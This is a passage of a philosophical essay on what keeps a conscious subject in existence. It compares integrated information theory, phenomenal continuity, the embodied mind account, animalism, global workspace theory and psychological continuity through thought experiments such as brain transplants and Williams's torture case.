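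A similar problem can arise while someone is awake. In *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025) point out that the boundaries of a complex depend on which neurons are firing as well as on how they are connected. The main complex, the one with the highest φs in the system, could therefore shift to different neurons from one time step to the next, even if the wiring stayed the same.

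Percy and Gómez-Emilsson illustrate this with a network of 19 units, but a simpler network of nine is enough. The nine units are in a row, numbered 1 to 9, and each is connected to its immediate neighbours. Units 1, 2 and 3 form the main complex. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson sort the possible changes by the length of the shortest path, counted in connections, from the old main complex to the new one.

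| Next main complex | Shortest path | What seems to happen to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Units 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0 (units 2 and 3 belong to both) | It stays, and its experience changes or expands |
| Units 4, 5 and 6 | 1 (from unit 3 to unit 4) | It moves next door, as a fire spreads to new ground while burning out on the old |
| Units 7, 8 and 9 | 4 (from unit 3 to unit 7) | Either it stays behind or it jumps |

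The last row shows the dilemma. If the subject stays in units 1, 2 and 3 while a new, larger subject appears in units 7, 8 and 9, the person talking to a researcher may not be the largest complex in their own brain. The theory permits this because it allows one brain to contain many complexes. But researchers could no longer assume that the region with the most integrated information is the one whose experiences the person reports.

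Suppose instead that the subject moves to units 7, 8 and 9 without passing through units 4, 5 and 6. No known physical process would carry it across. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson consider treating the subject as non-physical, which would mean revising the theory's account of what exists. They also consider appealing to quantum non-locality, but then the subject would have to be extremely small, or some remarkable physical structure would have to protect its quantum properties. Neither fits the usual assumption that neurons are the units of human consciousness.

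On this theory, being the main complex is just a rank and doesn't matter to being a subject, so a change of main complex is no reason to think that a subject has jumped. Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 have a φs of 1.01 and units 7, 8 and 9 have a φs of 1.00. The two sets share no units, so both are already complexes and both already support subjects. If the first set falls to 0.99, the second becomes the main complex, but neither has changed much. It would be very odd for the first subject to move at that point into units that already had their own subject, so in this version of the case it clearly stays where it is.

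The case is harder if units 1, 2 and 3 stop forming a whole just as units 7, 8 and 9 start to form one. Nothing left in the old place is worth calling a subject, so the subject has ended unless it jumps to units 7, 8 and 9.

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson also measure distance by counting connections, not by physical length. Neurons at opposite ends of a long nerve fibre are one connection apart, while two neurons side by side may have no direct connection. A move between neighbouring points in the diagram could therefore span much of the brain, so the worry about crossing space applies there too. Some of the old physical basis remains in use only when the complexes overlap.

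### Ways out of the dilemma

One response is to deny that subjects persist. On this view, which Percy and Gómez-Emilsson call empty individualism, new subjects come into existence at each time step, and nothing has to pass between them. This fits the idea of a structure that is constantly renewed, and the directed grid explains why each short-lived subject would feel time flowing. This view does not explain why people believe they have existed for hours. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson suggest that this belief is an illusion that depends on memory, with each new subject drawing on traces in the same brain.

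If every subject is gone within about 30 milliseconds, the claim that removing a critical part of the brain ends a particular consciousness loses most of its interest. That consciousness would have ended almost immediately anyway, so the surgery only affects which subjects come later, or whether any do.

It would also require proponents to reinterpret some of what they write. Comolatti and colleagues refer to "the stream of an individual consciousness", which would have to mean a series of subjects rather than one subject with a series of experiences. Tononi and Boly's claims about responsibility would also need to be reinterpreted.

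Percy and Gómez-Emilsson also consider a self that spans many complexes. They object that the complexes would cause everything, so the self would cause nothing further. This is a serious problem if the self is supposed to be an extra thing that is aware. It matters less to someone who thinks a lasting person just is a series of connected experiences, because such a series does not need causal powers beyond those of its members.

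Another response is that, in a healthy brain, each main complex may in fact always share units with the one before it, so that the distant case never occurs. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson suggest that researchers investigate this. Such overlap is plausible if, as the theory's proponents expect, the main complex usually occupies the same densely connected region towards the back of the cortex. But researchers cannot check this directly, because they cannot calculate φs for a brain.

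Even if it is true, overlap is a weak basis for identity. Dreamless sleep breaks the chain of overlapping complexes, because the last large complex of the evening has no large successor until the sleeper dreams or wakes. Overlap also allows every unit to be replaced. In the row of nine, the main complex could move from units 1, 2 and 3 to units 2, 3 and 4, and continue in this way, keeping two of its three units at each step. After six steps, or 180 milliseconds, it would consist of units 7, 8 and 9, the same units it would have reached by the problematic jump.

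If overlap at each step is enough for the subject to last, it has survived the loss of every part it started with, and no particular unit was critical as long as only a few were lost at a time. If overlap is not enough, defenders of the overlap view need to say what else has to carry over.

The remaining proposal is that the subject appears to jump because time is divided too coarsely. Thirty milliseconds is a long time for physical processes. Light could cross ten centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, although signals in the brain travel far more slowly. Within one step, the subject might make many small, local moves that together look like a jump.

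This conflicts with the exclusion rule, which applies to lengths of time as well as to sets of units. Only the time step that gives the highest φs counts, and shorter steps within it do not exist in their own right, so the subjects that were supposed to carry the original across would never have existed. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson suggest that the short steps might exist while they are happening and be absorbed into the longer step afterwards. Whether a subject existed at a given instant would then depend on what happened next, and they accept that the theory would need new mathematics for this.

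Shorter steps might not remove the jump anyway. If two distant sets have almost the same φs, a tiny change can switch which one has the higher value, however short the steps are.

### When a complex splits

The overlap test has no clear result when one complex becomes two. In the earlier example of two halves joined by a bridge, slightly weakening the bridge left two subjects where there had been one. Both halves overlap the old complex, so both pass the test for being the original subject, but one subject cannot be identical to two.

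Percy and Gómez-Emilsson ask in which successor the self would continue, and leave the answer to the theory's proponents. Grasso and colleagues cite the split brain as a case in which the cortex divides into more than one complex. This leaves open which complex, if any, continues the original subject.

One simple rule is that the subject continues in the half with the higher φs, which in the example is the left half, at 1.00 against 0.90. But if an injury had reduced the left half to 0.80 at the moment of the split, the original subject would have continued in the right half instead, although the right half itself was no different. Whether someone survives in one half of a brain would then depend on the condition of the other half, with which it no longer forms a single subject. People who deny that subjects persist do not have to choose between the halves, because on their view the undivided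 subject would have been gone 30 milliseconds later even without the split.

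## Continuity of experience as what keeps a subject in existence

Integrated information theory identifies a subject at each moment but has nothing that connects it to the subject a moment later. In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence* (2005), Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne start from that connection. They argue that a subject continues to exist for as long as its stream of consciousness does, whatever happens to its memories, beliefs and character.

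Most of Locke's present-day followers explain a person's survival by psychological continuity, the causal dependence of later memories, beliefs, intentions and traits on earlier ones. Dainton and Bayne also count themselves as followers of Locke, but they rely on phenomenal continuity, a relation between experiences. *The Phenomenal Continuity Criterion of Personal Identity is Unwarranted* (Erdenk, 2015) quotes their "inseparability thesis" that "all the experiences in a single (non-branching) stream of consciousness are co-personal", meaning that they belong to the same person. The word "non-branching" excludes cases in which a stream divides.

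To see the appeal of this view, suppose that someone has a toothache, and that while it continues, a machine takes ten seconds to erase their childhood memories, then their name, then their temperament. It is hard to find a point at which the sufferer ceases to exist and somebody else begins to feel the pain. Now suppose that the machine instead removes all experience but leaves memory and behaviour intact, turning the person into what philosophers call a zombie. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, criticises Dainton and Bayne on other grounds but shares their assumption that nobody could survive this.

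If people survive dreamless sleep, a subject can't need an unbroken stream of experience to keep existing, so most defenders of the continuity view also count a continuing power to produce experience as continuity. But they first need to explain what makes a stream of experience a single stream.

### Three models of experienced change

When a traffic light turns from red to green, people seem to see the change itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts explanations of this into three models:

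- **Cinematic:** Experience is a series of static snapshots. One is of red and the next is of green, and none of them contains the change.
- **Retentional:** A single momentary experience presents green as happening now and also represents red as just past.
- **Extensional:** The experience itself takes time. Its earlier part is of red, its later part is of green, and the two parts are experienced together.

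Experiences can occur one after another without anyone experiencing the succession. If one person hears a note and another person hears a higher note a moment later, nobody hears the pitch rise. The retentional and extensional models are both attempts to explain what else is needed, while defenders of the cinematic model usually say that people only seem to perceive change.

The extensional model suits Dainton and Bayne best, because it makes an earlier experience and a later one parts of the same whole. Experiences on the snapshot model have no such connection. On the retentional model, the red light survives only as a representation inside the present experience, and on many versions that representation could exist even if nobody had seen red. The directed grid that Comolatti and colleagues describe fits the retentional model.

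Critics of the extensional model ask what unites the successive parts of an experience. If a longer act of awareness unites them, that act has earlier and later parts of its own, which need a further act to unite them, and so on without end. A momentary act would stop the regress, which is one reason many philosophers have preferred the retentional model. Extensional theorists reply that the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. They hold that experiences a short time apart can be directly co-conscious, just as a sight and a simultaneous sound can, so nothing further has to unite them.

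The model probably requires a particular view of time. Presentists hold that only the present exists. If they are right, the earlier part of an experience no longer exists when the later part occurs. The encyclopedia compares relying on that earlier part to asking a non-existent brick to help hold up a wall.

### The overlap model on three notes

Dainton developed a version of the extensional model that Bertrand Russell and John Foster had proposed. Suppose a singer sings do, re and mi, and each note is long enough that a listener can experience only two successive notes together. The listener hears do rise to re, and then re rise to mi.

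Dainton holds that successive experiences overlap. When a listener hears do, re, mi, do-re is one experience and re-mi is the next, and the re in the first is numerically identical to the re in the second. The listener therefore has two experiences of succession but hears only three notes. If the two experiences were wholly separate, each would contain its own re, and the listener would hear re twice. Cutting the stream into blocks that share nothing would avoid the repetition, but if do and re made up one block, and mi and the next note another, the listener would never hear re rise to mi.

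In this example, do is directly co-conscious with re, and re with mi, but do is not directly co-conscious with mi. Direct co-consciousness over time is therefore not transitive. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat. "Lives next door to" is not transitive. Russell saw that direct co-consciousness over time cannot be transitive either. Otherwise, do would be experienced together with mi and every later note, and people would still be directly experiencing the first thing they saw and heard that morning.

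Sameness of subject must be transitive, so Dainton and Bayne need a second relation besides direct co-consciousness. They call two experiences phenomenally continuous if a chain of direct links connects them, however long the chain. Do and mi are continuous because both are directly linked to re. Someone who listened to half-second notes for a 16-hour waking day would hear 115,200 of them. The experience of each note would be co-conscious only with its neighbours, but the first and last would belong to the same stream.

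Dividing the stream into whole notes makes the structure look coarser than it is meant to be. An experience that lasts as long as two notes can also begin halfway through do and end halfway through mi. The end of do and the start of mi are then experienced together, although the start of do and the end of mi still are not. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, neighbouring experiences in a real stream may differ by no more than the smallest difference a person can notice.

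Overlap alone does not explain why the listener hears do leading to re and not the reverse, because if do is co-conscious with re, then re is co-conscious with do. Dainton adds that every experienced content has its own direction. A sustained note seems to renew itself continually, and he treats this flow as a basic feature of the sound, like its pitch.

Shaun Gallagher objected that he could find no overlaps in his own experience. Dainton replied that anyone who hears *do* run into *re*, hears *re* run into *mi*, and hears *re* only once has already found one. This is a good reply to Gallagher, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that two experiences at different times can be directly joined. Simon Prosser says he is not at all sure what such a join would be like, unless he was just keeping the earlier experience in short-term memory. Introspection seems unable to settle whether the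 experiences are joined or the earlier one is only remembered, since a listener who reflects while *mi* is sounding would presumably give the same report in both cases.

If experience comes in unconnected snapshots, no chain of overlapping experiences links one moment to the next, and phenomenal continuity cannot keep anyone in existence for longer than a snapshot.

### Williams's torture case

The best-known argument for putting the stream of consciousness ahead of memory and character uses a case that Bernard Williams devised for a different purpose. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), he imagined a process performed on two people, A and B, after which the person with A's body reports B's memories. It is natural to say that A and B have exchanged bodies. If they have, and someone is going to torture one of the bodies afterwards, A should hope that it is A's old one.

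Williams then told a story that seems different. The course notes *Williams on expectations and the self* quote its opening, in which a captor tells me that he will torture me tomorrow, but will first make me forget this announcement. Forgetting it is no comfort, because people can suffer things they did not expect. The captor adds that I will have forgotten everything else too, and then that I will have apparent memories that fit someone else's life. Each addition seems to make the prospect worse, and none seems to give me a reason to stop being afraid.

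But this is what happened to A's body in the first story. The first story suggests that A escapes the pain, and the second that A suffers it. Williams took the second reaction seriously and concluded that fear can extend to future pain whatever psychological changes come before it. This favours the view that a person's survival depends on the body rather than on memory and character.

Dainton and Bayne think that both reactions are right, because people imagine different things in the two versions. They use two fictional machines to separate these. One copies a person's psychology into another brain, and the other, a "stream diverter", redirects a stream of consciousness so that it continues in another brain without a break. In the table, a prisoner and a man called Smith exchange whatever the machines move.

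| What the machines move | What of the prisoner's stays in place | Where the prisoner is afterwards, on Dainton and Bayne's view |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology and stream | Body and brain | In Smith's body |
| Psychology only | Stream, body and brain | In the original body |
| Stream only | Psychology, body and brain | In Smith's body |

On this diagnosis, readers of the first story assume that A's experience moves with A's memories, as in the top row, while readers of the second assume that it continues where it was, as in the middle row. The prisoner goes with the psychology in the first story and with the body in the second, and only the stream of experience goes with the prisoner in both.

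This explains the conflict neatly, but the top two rows do not show that the stream matters most. They also fit a rule on which a person goes wherever at least two of the stream, the psychology, and the body with its brain go. That rule gives a different answer only in the bottom row, where it leaves the prisoner in the original body. Dainton and Bayne's supporters can reply that the prisoner's toothache would continue in Smith's body. This reply has some force, although people may be less sure of it than of their reaction to Williams's second story.

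The diverter also makes a subject jump to a new place by stipulation, and Percy and Gómez-Emilsson could find no known physical process that does this. If a stream can't leave the brain activity that produces it, the cases in the top and bottom rows could not happen. This objection doesn't apply to the middle row, which is the one that counts against psychological continuity.

### Duncan's argument from thinking

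Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on intuitions about imaginary machines. His argument begins with someone thinking "2 + 2 = 4":

1. The thinker can be certain that the thought exists and that they are its thinker.
2. Thinking it takes time, at least a few milliseconds.
3. So the thinker can be certain that they lasted for that long.
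4. The same is true of any brief stretch of unimpaired experience. Identity is transitive, so a subject lasts for as long as such stretches join up.

If this argument works, it rules out rival theories on which survival requires keeping one's memories or remaining the same animal. Duncan imagines a neuroscientist who erases all of someone's personal memories during the thought, and aliens who painlessly destroy everything except the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, which they keep working normally. The thinker still completes the thought and so survives.

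The argument so far shows only that a continuing stream is enough for survival. Duncan eliminates the alternatives to show that survival also requires the stream, or something essential to it. Anything a stream can continue without is not necessary for survival, either alone or combined with something else. That leaves theories on which either of two unrelated things would be enough, and these can lead to contradictions. Suppose that someone survives wherever their brain or their right arm goes, and a surgeon attaches Peter's right arm to Quinton. Peter would then be identical to both Quinton and the one-armed man with Peter's brain, even though they are two different people.

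Step 3 is the weak point. By the end of the thought, the thinker has only the evidence available then. If one subject had thought "2 + 2" and a new subject had finished the thought with a fresh trace of the beginning, the new subject would be just as certain of having thought it all. Duncan replies that thinking "2 + 2 = 4" is no different from seeming to think it, and that nobody can be mistaken about whose thought they are having. This is convincing for the part of the thought happening now, but it covers the earlier part only if that part belongs to the same experience, as it does on the extensional model. On a retentional model, someone could seem to have just thought "2 + 2" when nobody had.

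Duncan invites doubters to choose a shorter thought, but a five-millisecond thought would fit inside one of the 30-millisecond states that Tononi and Boly suggest for the human brain. Being certain of that thought would not show that a subject lasts into the next state. The argument gives people who already accept extended experience a strong reason to believe that subjects last, but it can't persuade those who think experience comes in snapshots.

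### Whether imagining survival shows that it is possible

Dainton bases much of his case on how easily people can imagine surviving drastic psychological change if their stream of consciousness continues. But people can also imagine impossible things. And when someone imagines an experience continuing from the inside, they automatically imagine it happening to somebody, which may be why the person having it always seems to be themselves.

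Suppose that the captor anaesthetises the prisoner, erases the prisoner's psychology and installs another during two hours of complete unconsciousness, then tortures whoever wakes up. Many people will feel less sure that the prisoner would be the one in pain than if the prisoner had stayed conscious throughout. But it would be surprising if an ordinary anaesthetic could make a survivable procedure fatal. Either the prisoner survives in both versions, or we were wrong to infer survival from the continuing experience in the conscious version.

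Defenders can reply that their rivals rely on imagined cases too. The argument for psychological continuity rests largely on imagined body swaps, so distrusting all such thought experiments would weaken both theories. This is a fair reply to a rival theory, but it gives no reason to think that the stream of consciousness is a reliable guide to survival.

### Subjects and persons

Gottlieb grants for the sake of argument that a subject lasts as long as its stream of consciousness continues, or something bridges the gaps in that stream. But he denies that the subject must remain a person, meaning someone who can be responsible for actions and whose future it makes sense to care about selfishly.

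In Gottlieb's first case, John dies and wakes in an afterlife, and his stream of consciousness continues. He has lost all his beliefs, desires and memories and can't form new ones, and he can't use his experiences in thinking or report them. Gottlieb compares each experience to hearing a drill outside for a quarter of an hour while too absorbed in conversation to notice it. John could eat lobster on a luxury cruise and taste it, but he could not recognise the taste, want more or remember the meal. Gottlieb concludes that before John died, he had no selfish reason to care what this being would experience.

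Pain is the obvious difficulty, because it seems reasonable to dread agony even if one will not be able to think about it. Gottlieb answers that a pain sensation may hurt only if the subject wants it to stop or has some other non-experiential mental state directed at it. John has no such states, so his pains might not hurt, but this answer depends on disputed theories of pain. If agony is bad just because of how it feels, John has a strong reason to fear an afterlife full of it.

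In Gottlieb's second case, John murders Bill, and a machine then replaces John's whole psychology while his stream of consciousness continues. The resulting man is gentle, remembers nothing of the crime and can't imagine wanting to commit it. Gottlieb holds that he is the same subject as the murderer but is not a candidate for blame.

These points threaten the use of Williams's case to support the claim that a subject lasts as long as its stream, though they don't refute the claim itself. That use of the case treats a person's fear as evidence of where they will be. If selfish concern properly follows psychological continuity, the prisoner has no good reason to fear the torture, even though the prisoner will be the one who feels it. Gottlieb can't say that the torture wouldn't hurt, because the prisoner has desires, including a desire for the pain to stop. Many people will find the fear more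 convincing than a theory that implies it is unjustified.

### Whether co-consciousness presupposes a subject

Peter van Inwagen raised a different worry, which Duncan discusses. Van Inwagen argued that one must find out whether the same thinker still exists before one can find out whether a consciousness has continued. If he is right, explaining the thinker's survival by the continuity of consciousness would be circular.

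Dainton's definitions avoid circularity because he treats co-consciousness as a basic relation that he can describe without mentioning who has the experiences. Experiences linked in chains by this relation form streams, and streams determine which experiences share a subject.

But the last step needs support. Kant's doubt about thoughts that pass between subjects applies equally to the experiences in a stream. Defining co-conscious experiences as those that one subject has together would bring back the circularity. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dainton instead ends up taking the self to be a set of capacities for experience that can contribute to a unified stream. If that is all a subject is, there is nothing further that could be replaced while the stream went on. But the inseparability thesis then follows largely from a view about what subjects are, so people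 who think of a subject as a separate owner of experiences will not accept it.

Another question is whether togetherness at a time and togetherness over time are the same relation. Dainton says they are, but he thinks that togetherness at a time is transitive, and togetherness over time plainly isn't. Bayne has noted this tension. If the relations are different, it is no longer obvious that togetherness over time joins experiences into one subject just because togetherness at a time does. Dainton replies that people know what it is like to experience things together, and that it is alike in both cases.

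Duncan avoids the circle differently, by identifying a stream through the parts that produce it. One need not know whose those parts are to ask whether they continue.

### Which parts are critical

If phenomenal continuity keeps a subject in existence, a part is critical only if losing it ends the stream of experience or, while the subject is unconscious, the power to produce that stream. So a part is not critical merely because it stores memories, beliefs or character traits. A subject could lose every memory of its life and still exist, although on Gottlieb's view the person might no longer exist.

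Ian Phillips suggests that the co-consciousness of successive experiences may itself be a form of memory that reaches back only a moment, for example to the note that has just sounded in a melody. If he is right, losing all memory, including this kind, could break the stream of consciousness.

Even a part that constitutes experience need not be critical. Erdenk discusses a woman with akinetopsia, damage to the brain that left her unable to see movement. She saw cars as a series of separate frames and had great trouble crossing the street. But she could still hear cars approach, and gradually learned to judge their distance by the sound getting louder. Her auditory experience remained continuous even though her visual experience did not. In principle, a subject might lose its senses one at a time and continue to exist until it lost the last strand of experience.

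Philosophers disagree about how much has to remain. Dainton and Bayne think "a few basic bodily feelings" would be enough. Peter Unger requires fairly sophisticated experience, and Duncan requires at least the capacity for some experience of oneself. So a part needed for self-experience but not for bodily feeling would be critical on Duncan's view but not on Dainton and Bayne's.

They also differ over whether a replacement can take over the function of a critical part. Duncan suggests comparing the parts responsible for consciousness just before and just after a change, and keeping only those present at both times. If those parts alone could still be conscious, the subject can have survived. Suppose, for illustration, that a brain has ten such regions and that any six of them can support consciousness. If a surgeon instantly replaces four with perfect copies, six originals remain, so the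 subject can have survived. If the surgeon replaces five, only five originals remain, and by this test the subject ends, even though the brain still has ten working regions.

Dainton's criterion has no such limit. It depends on whether the experiences before and after are co-conscious, or would be if the system were active. He writes that a subject whose capacities for experience are unchanged survives "even if one's brain has been turned into a lump of silicates". The review objects that many people may have the same range of possible experiences, so the range can't show which of them is the original. A perfect copy of a sleeping person, for example, would have that person's full range. Duncan's test rules out the copy because it shares no parts with the sleeper. Dainton has to say that the copy's experiences would not continue the sleeper's stream, and he can't appeal to the parts or causes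 that produce them.

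## The same brain or the same functions as what keeps a subject in existence

Unlike a perfect copy, a sleeper still has the original brain. Some philosophers think having the original brain determines who survives, whatever happens to the stream of experience. Others focus more on what the brain does than on the brain itself, and hold that a subject lasts as long as its memories, intentions and character continue.

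### The embodied mind account

The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan came to this question through the definition of death. He argued in *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* (1995) that each of us is essentially a mind, and that nobody can trace a mind separately from the brain that produces it. He later called this the embodied mind account. DeGrazia (2003), in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, quotes the later version, on which a person survives only if "enough of the same brain to be capable of generating consciousness or mental activity" continues to exist and function, and the brain does not divide between two successors.

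A brain can stop being "capable" of consciousness in two ways. The reticular formation, a network located mainly in the brainstem, works like an on-off switch for the rest of the brain. If an injury destroys it, the patient falls into a coma that no current treatment can reverse. McMahan holds that this patient still exists, because the cerebral hemispheres are intact and would produce the same mind again if someone could repair the reticular formation. If an injury destroys the hemispheres instead, replacing them with perfect duplicates could make the patient's body conscious again, but the mind would be a new one.

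McMahan's account therefore treats the parts of the brain that constitute consciousness differently from those that only enable it. A subject could survive a brainstem transplant but not the replacement of both hemispheres at once. This assumes that the brainstem only switches consciousness on and off. McMahan admits that some mental states might have their physical basis in the brainstem. A transplant would then mix elements of two minds, and there might be no fact about whether either had survived.

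He uses an imagined transplant to argue that a person goes with the brain rather than the body. Surgeons move a man's whole brain into the body of his identical twin, whose own brain was beyond repair. The patient who wakes up has the first man's memories and is amazed to see his old body on another table, where a new brainstem may be keeping it alive. Most people think this patient is the first man. If so, he is not identical to his old body, and he never was, since nothing can stop being itself and go on existing.

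### Core psychology and the pain test

In *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, Peter Unger (1990) reaches a similar position, which he describes as "psychologically aimed" and "physically based". The psychological part is what he calls core psychology, the basic capacities that normal people share, such as having experiences, reasoning simply and forming simple intentions. It excludes distinctive psychology, which includes someone's particular memories, tastes and plans. Two people can have exactly similar core psychologies, so the account also needs physical continuity to settle which person is which. On this account, someone survives if whatever physically produces their core psychology continues to do so without too sharp a break.

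The arrangement of the brain's material matters as well as the material itself. Rovane (1994), in *Peter Unger Identity, Consciousness and Value*, compares persons, as Unger understands them, with ships. A ship can survive being taken apart and reassembled. Unger thinks a person could not, because mental capacities exist only in a highly integrated system. New parts also need time to assimilate into that system, so it matters how quickly surgeons replace parts of a brain.

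In *The Survival of the Sentient*, Unger (2000) tests what people believe about their own survival by asking them to make a selfish choice about pain. The first case is a patient about to receive an artificial heart. The patient would obviously accept considerable pain now so that whoever wakes up after the operation is spared far worse pain, which suggests that the patient expects to be that person.

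Suppose surgeons exchange the brains of two exactly similar twins, and you are one of them. Unger thinks you would accept the early pain to protect the person who gets your brain, but not to protect the person who gets your body. Because the twins have the same memories and character, similarity can't explain the difference.

The test shows what people believe, which may not be true. It also assumes that selfish concern follows identity, and Derek Parfit, among others, denies this.

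### Animalism

Animalism is the view that each of us is a biological organism. Its best-known defender, Eric Olson, illustrates it with a case that Unger quotes. In it, your heart stops for ten minutes, and lack of oxygen kills the neurons of your cerebral cortex. The lower parts of your brain survive and maintain breathing, circulation and digestion. Olson thinks you still exist, alive but permanently without a mind. McMahan and Unger think you have ceased to exist.

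For an animalist, a part is critical to the subject only if the organism can't live without it. Even the brain may not be critical in this sense. McMahan, who is not an animalist, points out that ventilators have kept bodies functioning for more than three months after the whole brain has died, in some cases long enough for a pregnant woman's fetus to mature. On the animalist view, removing the cortex ends the experience but not the subject, so the removal claim is true only of the experience.

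The usual objection to animalism, the view that you are an organism, involves a cerebrum transplant. If animalism is true and your cerebrum is moved into another head, you stay behind without it, and somebody else wakes up with your memories. Animalists generally admit that this is hard to accept. DeGrazia replies that we value our mental lives so highly that we mistake what we identify with for what we are.

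Another reply describes much the same surgery differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which you have a tumour that will kill you unless surgeons replace your brain with a healthy donated one. The operation will destroy your memories, plans and preferences. Despite this terrible loss, it might still save your life. If that is not obviously false, then it is not obvious that a person always goes where their brain goes.

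Unger considers almost the same operation and reaches the opposite conclusion. In Olson's case, after the cortex dies, surgeons give the living body a new upper brain exactly like the old one before the damage. Unger expects you to refuse to suffer even moderate pain beforehand to spare the resulting person from torture. People may well answer differently if they hear the operation described as a treatment, much as their answers differ between the two versions of Williams's torture story. That weakens the objection to animalism, but it gives no reason to think that the patient survives.

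### How many beings feel the toothache

Animalists argue for their view that we are organisms by raising a problem for anyone who denies it. Suppose you have a toothache. The organism in your chair has your brain and nervous system, so it ought to feel the toothache too. If you are not that organism, two beings are in pain where there seemed to be one. It is also hard to see how you could know which of them you are, since the organism would have all the same reasons to believe it was the person.

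In 1995 McMahan answered that organisms, strictly speaking, feel nothing. He applied this to animals as well, arguing that if surgeons transplanted the brain of a golden retriever called Rufus, Rufus would go with it, so Rufus was never identical to his organism either. The drawback of this view is that it implies a living body with a healthy, working brain has no mental life of its own.

According to DeGrazia, McMahan later answered that a person is a part of an organism, and that the organism is conscious only because that part is. Similarly, when a driver sounds the horn, both the horn and the car make a noise, but there is only one noise. This answer is better because it lets the organism feel the toothache without adding a second toothache.

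DeGrazia then asks what this part is. It can't be the brain, since a corpse still has a brain after the subject has gone. If it is the *functioning* brain, the skull seems to contain two objects, a brain that can outlast its functions and another that can't.

But ordinary objects raise the same puzzle. If someone melts a bronze statue, the statue is gone but the bronze remains, although the two were in the same place and made of the same stuff. Unger makes the point with a brass ball and the piece of brass that composes it. So the puzzle is no special reason to reject the embodied mind account, though McMahan concedes that nobody who denies that we are organisms has adequately explained how we are related to our organisms.

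### Global workspace theory

Other accounts of consciousness focus on what the parts of a system do for one another and treat the material they are made of as secondary. The most influential in neuroscience is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later developed it into a model of the brain.

1. **Specialised processes.** Many processes run at once in the driver's brain without any awareness. One analyses sounds, another keeps the car in its lane, and others retrieve memories or plan movements.
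2. **Competition.** The results of these processes compete for a limited workspace, a network of neurons whose long fibres connect distant regions, especially at the front and sides of the brain. The strength of a signal and the driver's attention both affect which one wins.
3. **Ignition.** When the signal from the siren is strong enough, workspace neurons excite one another and the sensory areas that feed them. Activity rises abruptly and then sustains itself, while competing signals are held back. In many experiments with faint stimuli, theorists place this about 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. Weaker signals fade, though they can still influence behaviour.
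4. **Broadcast.** The workspace makes the siren available to the other processes. The driver can now remember it, mention it to a passenger, look in the mirror and pull over.

On this theory, the driver becomes conscious of the siren when information about it becomes available in this general way. Unity at a time consists in many processes having access to the same broadcast content. If the driver hears the siren and sees the flashing lights, the two experiences are unified because the workspace carries them together and the driver can use them together to decide what to do.

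This is close to access unity. The sight and the sound might have it without being co-conscious, unless conscious experience is just general availability.

Critics such as the philosopher Ned Block think there is more to experience than availability. They often cite an experiment by George Sperling, who flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People could name only about four letters, although many said they had seen all twelve. But if a tone indicated one row just after the letters vanished, they could name most of that row, whichever it was. Block infers that people experience more letters than enter the workspace.

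Defenders reply that most of the letters stay in an unconscious store until the tone directs attention to them, and that people otherwise have only a general impression of letters. Both explanations fit what people report. A large collaboration called Cogitate has used another kind of evidence, brain recordings, to test the theory against integrated information theory.

On this theory, a part of the brain is critical if no broadcast can occur without it. Losing the process that analyses sound would remove sound from consciousness, while losing the long-range connections could end consciousness altogether. If other connections, or an artificial device, took over the broadcasting, consciousness could resume.

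A theory of which states are conscious does not by itself settle whose consciousness it is or which subject persists. If two exactly similar drivers hear exactly similar sirens, there are two broadcasts and two subjects, even though the organisation is the same in both. Global workspace theory also has no rule that assigns Monday's broadcast and Tuesday's to one subject. One supporter of the theory could say that the subject is the same if the same neurons form the workspace, and so agree with McMahan. Another could say that the subject goes wherever the driver's memories and plans go.

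### Psychological continuity

The psychological continuity account, which Dainton and Bayne reject, holds that a subject goes wherever its memories and plans go. Its simplest version, often credited to Locke, says that a past person was you if you can remember that person's experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this fails. A student pays a library fine and still remembers it as a middle-aged lawyer. In old age she remembers her legal career but not the fine. By the memory test, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, but the old woman is not the student, which is impossible.

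The remedy is to count overlapping chains of memories, as Dainton and Bayne do with experiences, so that the lawyer links the old woman to the student. People remember nothing of dreamless sleep, so memory alone would still leave it out, and most current versions include other mental states. You believe that Paris is in France now because you believed it last night, and you kept that belief while you slept. Intentions and character traits persist in the same way.

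These causal links have to be of the right kind. Olson and Witt (2020), in *Against Person Essentialism*, note that many of your beliefs depend on what your mother believed and taught you, but this doesn't make you your mother. Sydney Shoemaker thinks that copying a mind from one brain to another would be the right kind of link, so a person could move between brains this way, but Unger disagrees.

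If Shoemaker is right, a part of the brain matters only because it carries memories, intentions and character. Something else could carry them instead, so no part is critical in itself.

The main difficulty is that a pattern can have more than one copy. If a machine copied your mental states into another brain and left you unharmed, two people would be psychologically continuous with you, and you can't be identical to both. Many philosophers therefore add that a person survives only if there is a single successor, the same condition that McMahan needs for divided brains. But according to the encyclopedia, if copying counts as continuity, this condition implies that the machine would end your existence even though it did nothing to your body. A more plausible reply is that copying doesn't count, because memories must persist through the continued working of the brain that formed them. This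 reply avoids the absurd result but makes the original brain important again.

### A patient who can only feel

The disagreements are easiest to see when someone can still feel but has lost nearly all her other mental capacities. Suppose an infection destroys all of Ruth's memories and her ability to form new ones, to reason and to think about herself. She can still feel pain, warmth and hunger.

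| View | What is critical | Does Ruth still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied mind account | Enough of the hemispheres to produce some consciousness | Yes |
| Unger's account of 1990 | The parts that produce core psychology, working as one system | Probably not, because she can't reason |
| Animalism | The parts that keep the organism alive | Yes, and she would even if she stopped feeling |
| Psychological continuity | Whatever carries memories, intentions and character | It depends on how much must carry over |
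| Global workspace theory | The parts needed for any broadcast | No verdict |

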